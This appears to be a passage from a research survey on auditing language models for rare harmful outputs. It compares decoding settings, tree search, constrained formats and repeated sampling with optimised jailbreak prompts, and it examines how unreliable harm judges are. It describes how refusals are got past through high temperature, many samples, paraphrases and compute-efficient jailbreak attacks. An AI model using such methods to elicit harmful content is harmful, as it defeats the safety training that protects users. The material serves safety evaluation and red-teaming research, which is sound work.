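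Default settings also complicate comparisons between models. BOA found witnesses for 34.4% of prompts on Gemma 3 4B, using temperature 1, p = 0.95 and k = 64. Llama's default settings are much narrower, which may explain some of the difference from its rate of 24.2%.

Not every model is weak under top-k. Lin and colleagues tested a model with latent adversarial training, a defence that trains a model to behave safely even when its internal states are disturbed. BOA found no witnesses under that model's default rule, and with k = 5 it found them for only three of the 128 prompts (2.3%).

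### What higher temperatures do to refusals

Huang and colleagues used repeated sampling rather than a tree search. They found that changing settings such as temperature was enough to substantially raise the rate of harmful responses from open models.

Very high temperatures used to be impractical because the output would be gibberish. If the 0.002 for "Here" in the table were instead spread evenly over 100,000 other tokens, those tokens would together have about 90% of the probability at temperature 2. Newer cut-offs adapt to the model's confidence and remove these unlikely tokens, so developers can use high temperatures to get more varied text.

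*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested how sampling affects refusals in seven open models, including recent Qwen and Gemma models, using 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts. For each prompt that a model refused under greedy decoding, the researchers sampled ten responses at temperature 2. Depending on the model and the test collection, 84% to 98% of the sampled responses were still refusals. But for 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts, at least one of the ten was a coherent response that didn't refuse. These last percentages overstate how often sampling produced a harmful response, because some of the refused prompts were harmless and a response can avoid refusing without giving anything dangerous.

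High temperature had much less effect on prompts that the models answered harmlessly under greedy decoding. For these prompts, only 0.7% to 1.4% of samples at temperature 2 were harmful.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran four open models on 876 harmful prompts at temperatures from 0 to 1, with five random seeds at each temperature. A judge labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts whose label changed between seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1, but full compliance was least common at temperature 1, at 3.0%.

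Larsen suggests that sampling at a higher temperature may produce less coherent text that fails to engage with the request. Another possible explanation is that raising the temperature makes each prompt's most likely outcome less likely. Suppose a single token determines whether the model complies. If it complies with a prompt 80% of the time at temperature 1, it complies 99% of the time at temperature 0.3. If it complies 1% of the time at temperature 1, the rate at 0.3 is about two in ten million. Raising the temperature can therefore reduce the average compliance rate while making rare harmful responses far more common. Howard and colleagues' main measure couldn't have detected the reduction, because it covered only prompts that the models refused under greedy decoding.

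Much of the instability in Larsen's study had little to do with dangerous requests. In a closer look at Llama, 89% of the 112 copyright-related prompts were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Some labels changed even with greedy decoding. Larsen attributes these changes to small numerical differences in the hardware and to inconsistent judging.

Howard and colleagues propose a fix that doesn't change the model. Their program first generates a response greedily and checks its opening against a list of known refusals. If the response keeps matching, the program returns it. Otherwise, it discards the text and samples from the original prompt at the high temperature. On average, this raised the share of refusals that remained refusals at temperature 2 from 91.9% to 98.3%, and it added only 2% to 4% to the median response time for prompts that the models didn't refuse.

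For an auditor, such a program is part of the decoding rule. When it detects a refusal, the response tree shrinks to a single path, and no harmful response to that prompt is possible. It gives no protection on prompts where the greedy response is harmful.

### What a required format does

Many applications need a model's output to fit a format, such as a yes-or-no answer or a record with named fields. Constrained decoding guarantees this by checking at every step which tokens the format permits. It sets the probability of every other token to zero (called masking) and rescales the probabilities of the permitted tokens to sum to 1.

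Rescaling can make text that the model would rarely produce much more likely. Say a user asks a legal question, and the model opens with "It" (as in "It depends") with probability 0.98, "Yes" with 0.015 and "No" with 0.005. If the format allows only "Yes" or "No", the probability of "Yes" rises from 0.015 to 0.75, and that of "No" from 0.005 to 0.25. A required format can also weaken refusals, since a refusal may not fit it.

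Masking also gives responses different probabilities than sampling freely and keeping only the responses that fit the format. Suppose a format permits two first tokens, A and B, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. The model puts 1% of its probability on continuations that fit after A, and 90% after B. A free sample then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 of starting with A and fitting, compared with 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for B, so 1.1% of the samples kept start with A. Under masking, half of all responses start with A, because the program chooses the first token without accounting for how likely the model's continuations are to fit. If only the responses that start with A are harmful, an auditor who filters free samples would underestimate the rate of harmful responses under masking by a factor of about 45.

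### Searching only the strings that fit a pattern

Auditors can use masking to narrow their search. *BEAVER* and BOA use a judge to evaluate the text they reach, but some kinds of harmful output, such as private phone numbers, have a fixed written form. For these, auditors can use a pattern to determine in advance which branches to follow.

*Validating Large Language Models with ReLM* (2022) describes a program of this kind, ReLM, whose first version worked mainly with GPT-2 models. The auditor supplies a model, a decoding rule, a search order and a regular expression, a compact notation for a set of strings. For instance, one short expression covers all ten million seven-digit numbers. ReLM returns the strings that match the expression and can occur under the decoding rule. A phone number that the model memorised won't appear in the results if top-k excludes one of its digits.

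ReLM converts the expression into a finite automaton, a network of states in which each permitted token leads from one state to the next. A string can have several routes through the network because a model may be able to write "The" as one token or as several smaller ones. An auditor has to add up the probabilities of all the routes to get the string's full probability.

*Replicating ReLM Results* (2025) explains that the program can move through this network at random or with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route. If the length of each step is the negative logarithm of the token's probability, the shortest route is the most probable string, so the search finds the most probable matches first. BEAVER searches in a similar order, but here the tree excludes branches that can't match.

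A forced format can greatly reduce the search. If every digit is one token, searching all seven-digit numbers takes 1 + 10 + 100 and so on up to 10^6, or about 1.1 million forward passes. At BEAVER's average speed on secure code, that would take about 77 minutes. The search would give the exact probability that the response starts with each seven-digit number, and a complete ranking of the numbers. Without the forced format, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would allow 10^35 possible seven-token texts.

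An auditor who wants the total probability of an event, rather than a list of strings, can use the general framework in *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2022). The paper breaks questions about future events in a sequence into simpler pieces and shows that a model can always be constrained to the sequences that satisfy a question.

An auditor can use a constrained model as the proposal model in importance sampling, so that every draw fits the format. Each response's weight is the product of the shares of probability that the mask kept at each step. In the example with A and B, the mask keeps everything at the first step and then 1% after A or 90% after B. Half of the draws have a weight of 0.01 and half 0.9, so the average is 0.455, which is the exact probability that an unconstrained response fits the format.

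Regular expressions work when someone can write down the harmful text in advance, such as a known password, an address or a particular insecure line of code. No regular expression covers every way to explain how to do something dangerous, and a narrow one would miss most of them.

### How far an exhausted search carries over

A complete search of an open-ended tree is possible only with cut-offs. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, refusals averaged about 12 tokens, and a tree of that depth has about 950 end points at BOA's average number of candidates per step. Llama 3.1 8B had more candidates per step and refusals of about 23 tokens, which gives about 280 million end points. With all its optimisations, BOA judged fewer than 10,000 responses per prompt on average, so it unsurprisingly fully searched far more trees for the larger model.

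In the toy example, a search at temperature 0.6 with p = 0.9 would have to follow only "I" at the first step. If it found no harmful response starting with "I", that would prove that none can occur at these settings. The proof would not hold for top-k sampling with k = 4, where "Sure" has a probability of 0.8%.

A proof that no harmful response is possible carries over to stricter sampling rules. If none is possible with k = 20, none is possible with k = 10, because every response possible with k = 10 is also possible with k = 20. The same is true of a lower p, or of a lower temperature with the same p if the program applies the temperature before the p cutoff.

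Limits on the harm probability don't carry over in this way. Suppose two harmless tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and a harmful one has 0.3. With k = 3, the harm probability is 30%. With k = 2, the cut-off removes the less likely harmless token, and the harm probability rises to 37.5%. A stricter rule can therefore make harm more likely if it doesn't remove every harmful option.

### Who controls the settings

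Anyone who runs an open-weight model can choose any decoding rule, so an audit under the developer's recommended settings covers only the users who keep those settings. For these models, an auditor should test the most permissive rule that someone might plausibly use.

The leading commercial services have removed most of this choice, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 when reasoning is on. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Claude Fable 5.2 keeps its predecessor's limits on sampling settings and on supplying the start of a response. It also rejects requests that force the model to call a tool. Amazon's model card for Claude Fable 5.1 lists 1.0 as the only accepted temperature and 0.99 as the only accepted top-p.

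Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k for its Gemini interface on July 21, 2026. In its migration guide, Google tells developers moving to Gemini 4 to remove all three settings, along with any pre-written start of a response, explaining that "the model manages its own sampling". On two of the models released that July, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the service ignores custom values without rejecting the request, according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. A tester who sets the temperature to 0 on either model may believe the results come from greedy decoding when they come from Google's own sampling rule.

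When a company fixes the sampling settings, an audit of those settings is more relevant to users because they can't switch to riskier ones. The company is also responsible for repeating the audit whenever it changes the settings, since outsiders may have no way to notice the change.

Users still control the format. Anthropic lets most customers require output that matches a structure they define, except organisations that manage their own encryption keys, which can't use this feature on Claude Fable 5.2. If a service enforces the structure by masking, each customer's format creates a different decoding rule that an audit of free-form responses doesn't cover.

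## What does output search find that prompt attacks miss, and what does it miss?

A safety test can miss a failure because the tester used the wrong prompt or drew too few responses to the right one. Prompt attacks address the choice of prompt. Some optimise a string of text that makes the model more likely to comply when added to a harmful request. In others, a second model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies, or a program tries thousands of slightly altered versions. Most check only one response to each prompt. Output search keeps the prompt fixed and covers many possible responses to it.

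Suppose one wording in every 100 produces a harmful response 10% of the time, and the others almost never do. An auditor who picks one wording at random and draws 1,000 responses to it has about a 1% chance of seeing harm. Drawing one response to each of 1,000 random wordings raises that chance to 63%. If every wording instead produces harm 0.1% of the time, both plans have a 63% chance of finding it. So when new wordings take no effort to produce, an auditor who only wants to find harm does at least as well, on average, by using a new one for every response. Repeating a prompt makes more sense when good prompts are hard to find, or when the auditor needs to know about one prompt in particular.

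### More responses to the same prompt

Repeated sampling alone finds many harmful responses that checking a single response misses. When Angell and colleagues went from one greedy response to 10,000 samples per request, the share of requests with at least one harmful response rose sharply for all five models. It rose from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4 and from 16.6% to 99.5% for Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model.

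Which model looks safer can also depend on how many times each request is repeated. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful responses to 1.6% of requests. In a smaller test with 100 samples per request, Qwen gave a harmful response to 17% of requests and Llama to 11%. After 10,000 samples, the order reversed, with Llama at 74.0% and Qwen at 63.9%. This is probably because more of Llama's requests have a very low probability of producing a harmful response, which only shows up after thousands of samples.

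Search can also find harmful responses to attack prompts that seem to have failed. Lin and colleagues ran BOA on prompts from two published attacks, which researchers normally score on the greedy response alone. On Llama 3.1, an attack that optimises a string succeeded for 25% of prompts under greedy decoding, while BOA found a harmful response above its likelihood threshold for 39%. On Qwen 3, with an attack that uses another model to rewrite requests, the figures were 13% and 47%. If the test used the usual 128 prompts, 111 of the Qwen prompts failed under greedy decoding, and BOA found such a response for at least 43 of those.

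Lin and colleagues conclude that an attack opens many harmful paths at once, of which greedy decoding shows at most one. Their results without an attack fit this, since BOA found witnesses for only 21% of unaltered requests to Qwen 3, less than half the figure with the attack. But the comparison with greedy decoding doesn't show how much of the gain requires a tree search. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found witnesses for 14% of the unaltered requests, so repeated sampling might also have found them for many of the attacks that seemed to fail under greedy decoding.

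### A different wording of the same request

Even ordinary rewording of a request can change the probability of a harmful output. Angell and colleagues asked another model, Grok-3, to write 25 paraphrases of each request, of the kind that different users might type. Grok-3 refused for four requests related to biosecurity, which left 309. They then used importance sampling to estimate the harm probability for each wording, and found that it often differed by several orders of magnitude between wordings of the same request.

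One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For Phi-4, the estimated harm probability was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst paraphrase. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about one in eight million to 28%. The low estimates are uncertain, because importance sampling can miss some kinds of harm, so the true ratios may be smaller. The high ones are easier to check, and Angell and colleagues did so with ordinary samples:

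| Model | Original, greedy | Original, 100 samples | Original, 10,000 samples | Worst paraphrase, 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 11% | 74.0% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 17% | 63.9% | 64% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 5% | 27.1% | 31% |

For two of the three models, 100 responses to the worst paraphrase revealed about as much as 10,000 responses to the original request. This comparison is rough because the columns with 100 samples cover 100 of the requests, while the other two cover all 313.

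This didn't save the auditor any work, since finding the worst paraphrase took about 500 importance samples for each of the 25 candidates, or 12,500 per request. But the auditor learned that an ordinary user could come across a risky wording by accident, which no number of responses to the original wording would have revealed.

Some paraphrases also made the request more innocent. One original asked for help using a credit card dispute to "trick" a shop into giving a refund. The paraphrase kept the admission that the customer was at fault but dropped the mention of tricking the shop. A model might reasonably be more willing to answer the paraphrase, so not all of the increase comes from treating the same request inconsistently.

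Still, with shifts this large, a clean result for one wording is very weak evidence about another. This is true even of sound bounds, since a proof that a prompt's harm probability is below 10^-4 covers only that exact sequence of tokens and no longer applies if a user changes one word.

An auditor who has estimates for many wordings can forecast the worst one that users will hit upon. If F(τ) is the share of wordings with a harm probability of at most τ, then

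P(at least one of n wordings exceeds τ) = 1 − F(τ)^n

For example, if 99.9% of wordings have a harm probability of at most 10%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 randomly drawn wordings exceeds 10%. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases and accurately predicted the results for the other 70%. They split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every request probably had paraphrases in both groups. The test therefore shows that the method can predict results for new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting results for new kinds of request.

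### Better prompts or more samples?

Optimising a prompt takes much more computation than paraphrasing one. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) examines how an attacker should divide a fixed amount of computation between improving the prompt and drawing responses. The study covered five attacks on four small open models, using 100 harmful requests. Depending on the attack, one step of improving the prompt took as much computation as drawing 35 to 392 extra responses of 256 tokens.

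Standard attacks spend almost all their computation on optimising the prompt. One widely used string-optimising attack draws a single response at the end, which accounts for less than 0.01% of its computation. Beyer and colleagues found that the most efficient way to match the harm from such attacks was to stop optimising much earlier and draw 100 to 200 responses, which cut computation by up to a factor of 100. With equal computation, drawing more responses raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points. It made little difference whether the responses all came from the final prompt or from earlier versions of it.

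The results for the string-optimising attack show how the two kinds of effort combine. The figures are the share of requests for which the attack got at least one harmful response:

| Model | 5 steps, 1 response | 5 steps, 50 responses | 250 steps, 1 response | 250 steps, 50 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 11% | 44% | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 46% | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 1% | 7% | 2% | 11% |
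| Llama 2 7B, "deeply aligned" | 0% | 4% | 4% | 52% |

After 250 steps, Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 if the tester draws one response, but less safe if the tester draws 50. The more striking result is in the last row, for the kind of model that Qi and colleagues trained to return to a refusal after starting a harmful answer. Drawing 50 responses after a little optimisation produced harm for 4% of requests, as did drawing one response after a lot of optimisation. Drawing 50 responses after a lot of optimisation produced harm for 52%. A 1.5% chance of harm per response would explain a gap like this, because the chance of at least one harmful response in 50 would be 53%.

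Beyer and colleagues suspect that the training taught the model to recover from only a narrow class of compliant openings. Circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal states when it starts to produce harmful content, resisted the same combination much better.

Optimising the prompt mainly made refusals rarer. The judge's harm scores fell into rough clusters for refusals, compliant but incomplete or irrelevant answers, and harmful answers. Among the responses that complied, the share that was seriously harmful hardly changed. This fits the view that safety training acts as a barrier near the start of a response. A tree search gets past the barrier by trying unlikely openings, and an attack gets past it by making those openings likely.

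In several attacks, later versions of the prompt were barely better than the first. Only string optimisation, and to a lesser extent rewriting by another model, improved the prompts consistently. An attack that draws a response at every step could therefore get much of its success from the number of responses it draws, even if its inventors credit the prompts.

Sampling without any attack can produce harmful responses to many requests, but not all. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 46% of the plain requests within 50 samples and to 65% within 1,000. With a prompt optimised for 250 steps, 50 samples were enough for 84%. However, each optimisation step took about as much computation as generating 92 responses, so the optimised attack used roughly 23 times as much computation as the 1,000 plain samples. A shorter optimisation was more efficient. Five steps and 50 samples reached 64%, using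 about as much computation as 510 responses.

The optimised prompts in that comparison came from a new variant of the attack, which looks for prompts that make the model's first token as unpredictable as possible. The standard version pushes the model towards one fixed compliant opening. When the tester samples one response from the fully optimised prompt, the new variant does worse than the standard one on most of the models. With 50 responses, it does about as well on every model except the one with circuit breakers. It seems to work by making the responses more varied, so that repeated sampling can turn up a harmful one. All of the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the best split of the budget may be different for larger ones.

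BOA found almost no witnesses when it searched the model with latent adversarial training, even under top-k sampling. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the defence works throughout the response tree. It is good evidence for the prompts they searched, but the deeply aligned Llama 2 also looked safe until the attack had 250 steps to improve the prompt. The two defences work differently, so Llama 2's failure doesn't predict that latent adversarial training will fail too. A convincing test would run the search on prompts optimised against the defended model itself.

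### A certificate over many prompts

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues combine the two approaches more formally. They define a large set of adversarial prompts, draw 300 at random, and use BEAVER to bound the harm probability of each one. Each bound covers every possible response to the prompt, up to a limit of 16 or 32 tokens. They then use a Clopper-Pearson interval to extend the result from the 300 prompts to the whole set, with a stated level of confidence.

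Each prompt consists of an ordinary request and a system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's message. A program writes the system prompts from a bank of personas and randomly inserts sentences that pressure the model to comply. This produces 10,000 prompts for the privacy task, 4,096 for secure code and 5,000 for toxicity. BEAVER can process the 300 prompts sampled for a task in under 25 minutes on one graphics processor, or on two for the largest model.

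The certificate counts a prompt as risky if BEAVER proves that its harm probability is above 10%. For each of the five models, at least 42% of the privacy prompts are risky, with 95% confidence. The minimum is 27% for secure code and 14% for toxicity. (The paper's introduction gives 42% for all three tasks, but its detailed results support that figure only for privacy.) The models differ most on toxicity, where the minimum is 14% and 26% for the two Qwen3 models and between 83% and 90% for the other three.

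These are minimum figures, because prompts that BEAVER can't settle count as not risky. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, BEAVER proved that 54 of the 300 prompts were risky and 142 were safe, but couldn't settle the other 104. The certificate therefore establishes only that the risky share is between 14% and about 58%, the upper figure if all the unsettled prompts are risky, which is a wide range for a model card.

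The guarantee also covers only prompts in the set, which excludes optimised strings and personas that aren't in the bank. Even within the set, it describes how common risky prompts are, while an attacker needs only one. If one prompt in 10,000 reliably broke the model, a sample of 300 prompts would miss it 97% of the time. Sampling prompts can therefore miss rare failures, just as sampling responses can.

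### Can a long enough prompt bring out any rare behaviour?

There is a theoretical argument that the two kinds of failure are connected, so that a behaviour with a tiny probability today is one that the right prompt can make common. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a version of this. They treat the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved component and a well-behaved one:

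P = α × P(ill-behaved) + (1 − α) × P(well-behaved)

Safety training makes α, the weight of the ill-behaved component, small. But sentences in the prompt that are typical of that component are evidence that it is generating the text, so they increase its weight according to Bayes' rule. On average, each such sentence multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved component by at least e^β, where β measures how easy the two components are to tell apart.

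Take α = 10^-6 and β = 5, so that each sentence multiplies the odds by about 148. The odds start at one to a million. They are about 1 to 6,700 after one sentence, 1 to 45 after two, and 3 to 1 in favour of the ill-behaved component after three. If α were 10^-12, the attacker would need only about three more sentences, because the required length grows with the logarithm of 1/α. The full theorem scores behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and guarantees a prompt of length

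(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

that brings the model's average score to within ε of γ, or lower. Here γ is a negative number that the ill-behaved component's average score never exceeds, and the length is in sentences.

Wolf and colleagues extend the result to common safeguards. If a developer puts a protective system prompt before the user's text, the attacker's prompt has to grow in proportion to the system prompt's length. If the developer draws n responses and shows the user only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs log(n)/β more sentences, which is about 1.4 for n = 1,000 and β = 5. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the well-behaved component, so the attacker has to write more in total.

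The paper's abstract states the conclusion for any behaviour with a finite probability, but the theorem assumes more. The ill-behaved component must have a fixed positive weight, behave badly on average after every prompt, and remain distinguishable from the other component however long the text gets. Without these assumptions, the conclusion can fail. Suppose a model writes a harmful sentence with probability 10^-6 each time, whatever came before. The behaviour has a positive probability, but no prompt can make it more likely. This example is unrealistic because real models respond strongly to context, but some of the rare harm that a search finds could be similar, such as when an odd token happens to lead to harmful text.

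For the same reason, an auditor can't put an estimated harm probability into the formula in place of α, the component's weight before any prompt. The two are related only if the harm for a prompt comes entirely from a persistent ill-behaved component. In that case, the component's weight after the prompt is at least as large as the harm probability, so even if that probability were one in a million, about three more sentences of prompting would bring the component to even odds at β = 5.

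The experiments support the mechanism more than the assumptions. Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to behave badly and used it as a stand-in for the badly behaved component. About three sentences of the copy's text changed the original model's behaviour, close to the theory's prediction. But the tests concerned agreeableness and attitudes to immigration, which are very different from detailed instructions for causing harm. The estimate of β was about five times higher for the safety-trained model than for its base model. This suggests safety training could make bad behaviour rarer but easier for a prompt to single out, which Wolf and colleagues leave as a conjecture.

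*Mission Impossible* (2024) reaches a related conclusion without dividing the model into good and bad components. It assumes that an attacker who changes the prompt can shift the model's output distribution only a limited distance. The chance of finding a successful prompt then increases with that distance and with the number of harmful answers relative to safe ones. A prompt counts as successful if its probability of producing a harmful answer exceeds a small threshold p, because an attacker who sends it about 1/p times can expect one harmful answer.

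## How far can the judge of harm be trusted when harm is rare?

Suppose a prompt leads to harm with probability 10^-5, and the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000. In a million samples, the judge will flag about 10 harmful responses and 1,000 harmless ones. Only about 1% of the flagged responses will be harmful, so an auditor who treats every flag as correct will estimate the probability of harm at about 0.1%, which is 100 times too high.

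The same judge would be adequate for a prompt with a harm probability of 10%. A million samples would then give 100,000 true flags and 900 false ones, so 99% of the flags would be right.

Subtracting the expected number of false flags doesn't make the estimate reliable, because the actual number typically varies by about 32 between sets of a million samples. That is about three times the 10 true flags the auditor is trying to count. The auditor would also need to know the judge's error rate precisely. If it were 1.1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, there would be 100 extra false flags. Measuring the rate to within 10% takes about 100 false flags, so someone would have to label about 100,000 harmless responses by hand.

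The judge's mistakes can distort an importance sampling estimate even more, because a single mistake can carry a large weight. In the earlier example with two harmful answers, the harm probability was 10^-4 and a refusal had a weight of about 2. Wrongly flagging one refusal among 1,000 draws would add 0.002 to the estimate, which is 20 times the correct value.

### Why a search is more exposed than sampling

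Under ordinary sampling, text that the judge misjudges appears only as often as the model happens to produce it. A search guided by the judge moves towards whatever the judge scores highly, including text it scores too highly. In BOA, the judge's scores decide which branches to extend, and its verdict ends the search. If the judge overrates some kind of harmless text, such as a confident list of steps with no useful content, the scores lead the search to that text and the judge then wrongly accepts it as a witness.

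BOA's look-ahead also gives unlikely tokens an equal chance early in a response, which produces text unlike the model's usual output. The judge's error rate on ordinary responses may not apply to this text.

BOA judged almost 10,000 responses per prompt on average. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 1,000, nearly every search would end with a false witness, but Lin and colleagues found no witness for 97 of the 128 prompts on Llama 3.1 8B. Either the judge errs much less often than that on most prompts, or the refusal filter removes most of the responses it would wrongly flag. The judge's errors could still be concentrated in a few prompts, so some of the 31 witnesses could be false.

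*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) points out that attacks that try many responses have a similar advantage, because every extra response is another chance for a false flag. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured this for an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request with slightly altered prompts. In one comparison, that attack had the highest reported success rate of the attacks, but the lowest after a correction for false flags. The evidence that attacks learn to exploit a judge's scores directly is weaker. Human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat as the attacks progressed, but the judges' scores didn't consistently rise.

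### How BOA got its judge

Lin and colleagues tried five versions of a language-model judge and a simple word filter on Llama 2 7B, and kept the one with the highest discovery rate:

| Judge | Numerical precision | Prompts with a witness |
|---|---|---|
| Word filter | Not applicable | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16-bit | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 16-bit | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 4-bit | 60.0% |
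| Qwen2.5-3B | 4-bit | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16-bit | 70.0% |

The discovery rate is a poor way to choose a judge because it rises both when a judge recognises more harm and when it raises more false alarms. A judge that flagged everything would score 100%. The comparison has no human labels to distinguish real harm from false alarms. Qwen2.5-7B is larger than the judge with the highest rate but found fewer witnesses, which could mean that it missed harm or that it raised fewer false alarms.

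The differences are also small, probably about one prompt between neighbouring rows. All but one of the rates are multiples of 5%, and the exception, 52.6%, is 10 out of 19, so the test probably used about 20 prompts. Moving to 4-bit precision lowered one rate from 70% to 65%, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign that accurate scoring matters, but it raised the Coder model's rate from 55% to 60%.

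The main results give a discovery rate of 7.0% for the same Llama 2 model, compared with 70% in the judge comparison. Lin and colleagues don't explain the gap, and the appendix doesn't give the prompts, likelihood threshold or decoding rule for the judge comparison. Choosing 20 easy prompts from the usual 128 probably can't account for the gap, because a 70% rate would require 14 witnesses and 7.0% of 128 is only 9. The comparison dates from BOA's development, so the prompts, settings or program may have been different.

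BOA's scoring judge is told to assess whether a response delivers exactly what the user requested, and to ignore moral and legal considerations. Disclaimers don't lower the score, which makes sense because a response can warn the user and then comply. But the criteria measure compliance, not whether the content is correct or would help anyone do harm.

### Word lists

Nazeri and colleagues mostly avoided language-model judges. For requests about an explosive, they counted a response as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names. For one request about robbery, the keyword list included everyday words such as "fire" and "gun", so a refusal that mentioned the penalty for carrying a gun would count as harmful.

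Many of the responses that the search found begin with a warning and then give general information. One lists the explosive, under another name, as one of its own ingredients. People could disagree about how harmful these responses are, but a word list can't distinguish them from competent instructions. It would also miss instructions that used other names for the same chemicals.

A word list does have the advantage of giving the same verdict every time, which the proof needs. What the proof then establishes is a lower bound on the probability that a response contains a listed word. To turn it into a statement about harm, an auditor has to subtract the false flags:

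P(harmful) ≥ P(flagged) − P(flagged but harmless)

A proven lower bound of 10^-7 on the probability of harm drops to zero if the judge wrongly flagged harmless responses with a total probability of 10^-7. For an upper bound, the auditor has to add the probability of harmful responses that the judge misses. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that BEAVER's guarantees are also relative to the judge.

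### Judging a response before it ends

Nazeri and colleagues' program adds the full probability of a flagged branch to its lower bound because it assumes that a harmful beginning stays harmful whatever follows. This assumption is safe for a leaked email address, which no later sentence can take back. It is less safe for computer code, where a later line may fix a problem, and for claims that the model later corrects. Suppose a flagged beginning has a probability of 10^-4 and the model retracts the harmful part in 60% of continuations. The program would add 10^-4 to its lower bound, but the complete responses that remain harmful have a total probability of 4 × 10^-5.

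BEAVER's standard method judges only complete responses, so it doesn't need to assume that a violation will persist as the text continues. Suresh and colleagues let it stop early when later text can't undo a violation. For toxicity, they guarantee this by counting a response as toxic if any beginning of it scores 0.5 or more. A response that quotes an insult and then condemns it could count as toxic even if the full text scores below 0.5. For insecure code, they assume that violations of their rules persist.

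The climate misinformation response in the appendix of the BOA paper refuses to write the requested thread, writes it anyway, and then rebuts its claims one by one. A judge would call the response harmless if it stopped after the first sentence, but harmful if it stopped after the thread. The verdict on the full text depends on which kind of harm the auditor is concerned about. Someone who reads all of it would probably not be misled, but someone who wants to spread misinformation can copy the thread and leave out the rebuttal.

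A model can refuse and then comply, so a harmless beginning never proves that the whole response is harmless. The conference version of BOA handles this better than the 2025 version, which abandoned any branch containing a listed refusal word. The conference version looks for refusal phrases in the first two sentences, but reverses the label if it later finds signs of compliance, such as code or a series of steps. It gives responses that still look like refusals a very low priority instead of discarding them, so the search may run out of time before it returns to them.

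### What people find when they check the flags

*A Coin Flip for Safety* measures false flags most directly. The researchers attacked four open models and used StrongREJECT, a widely used judge model, to select responses that looked harmful. People then read 6,642 of the flagged responses and rated only 1,437 of them, or 22%, as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses, but it also says that the lowest harm ratings were the most common, which supports the 22% figure.) The raters counted even partial compliance as harmful, and they accepted instructions that wouldn't work as long as the response was an attempt to comply.

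Angell and colleagues used the same judge for their 10,000-sample experiment. They counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful, while *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted scores above 0.5. The two rules are identical if the judge gives only the five scores that Angell and colleagues list, which run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Suppose that 22% of the flags were correct in their experiment too, and that the errors were independent. A request with one flagged response would then have a 22% chance of having produced real harm. The chance would be 39% with two flags and 92% with ten. The true share of correct flags may well be higher, because Angell and colleagues used plain requests rather than attacks, which can distort a model's output.

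The 22% can't be converted into a false-alarm rate, because nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT didn't flag. The "coin flip" in the title refers to four other judges, whose accuracy was close to 50% on 2,746 of the flagged responses, half of them harmful. The harmless half were all responses that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged, so the four judges would do much better on a normal mix with plenty of plain refusals.

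A panel of judges doesn't solve the problem, because judges can share the same mistakes. On several requests in the study, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) reports somewhat better results with panels, which agreed with human ratings more than single judges did. But even the best panels were sensitive to superficial features of the text. Apologetic wording alone could shift a judge's preference between two sources by up to 98%.

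*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found that changing the style of a response could raise the share of harmful responses a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. This sensitivity to style matters for rare harmful responses, which often mix an apology with compliance. Deliberate manipulation of the text made some judges miss every harmful response.

The judge's verdicts also depend on how its instructions are worded. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had one judge model grade the same responses from six models using 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the variation came from rephrasing rather than from changes to the judging procedure. The harmful share varied by 39.6 points for copyright requests and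 by no more than 5.4 for any other category. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which verdicts are right.

Changing the definition of safety given to a judge may have less effect than an auditor expects. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they were unlikely to change their verdicts when the context or the definition conflicted with how they already judged safety.

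### What a better procedure can repair

Suresh and colleagues reply that benchmarks and attack studies use the same judges, so if the judges are unreliable, so is all of that work. Beyer and colleagues criticise the judges at length but also present the counterargument that only automated judging is practical at scale. Both points are fair, but a rare-harm audit needs a far better judge than a benchmark does. One false flag in 1,000 barely changes a benchmark's reported harm rate of 20%.

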